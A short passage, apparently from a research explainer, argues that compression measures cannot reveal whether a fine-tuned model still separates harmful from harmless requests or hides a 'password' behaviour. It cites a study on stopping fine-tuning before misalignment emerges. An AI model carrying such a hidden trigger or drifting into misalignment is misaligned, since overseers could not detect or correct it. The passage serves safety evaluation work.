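Developers can't use a compression measure to tell whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They would have to check that with probes and refusal tests. They also can't conclude from a steady value that a model is safe to release, because the password direction would barely have changed that value.

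Direct tests have better evidence behind them than compression does for deciding when to stop fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping at the last checkpoint before misalignment, usually between steps 8 and 24 of 40, preserved most of the coding skill. This worked in all four model families they studied and required no access to the models' activations. For preference training, developers could track accuracy on held-out preference pairs alongside safety tests, and stop when accuracy levels off or safety scores begin to fall.
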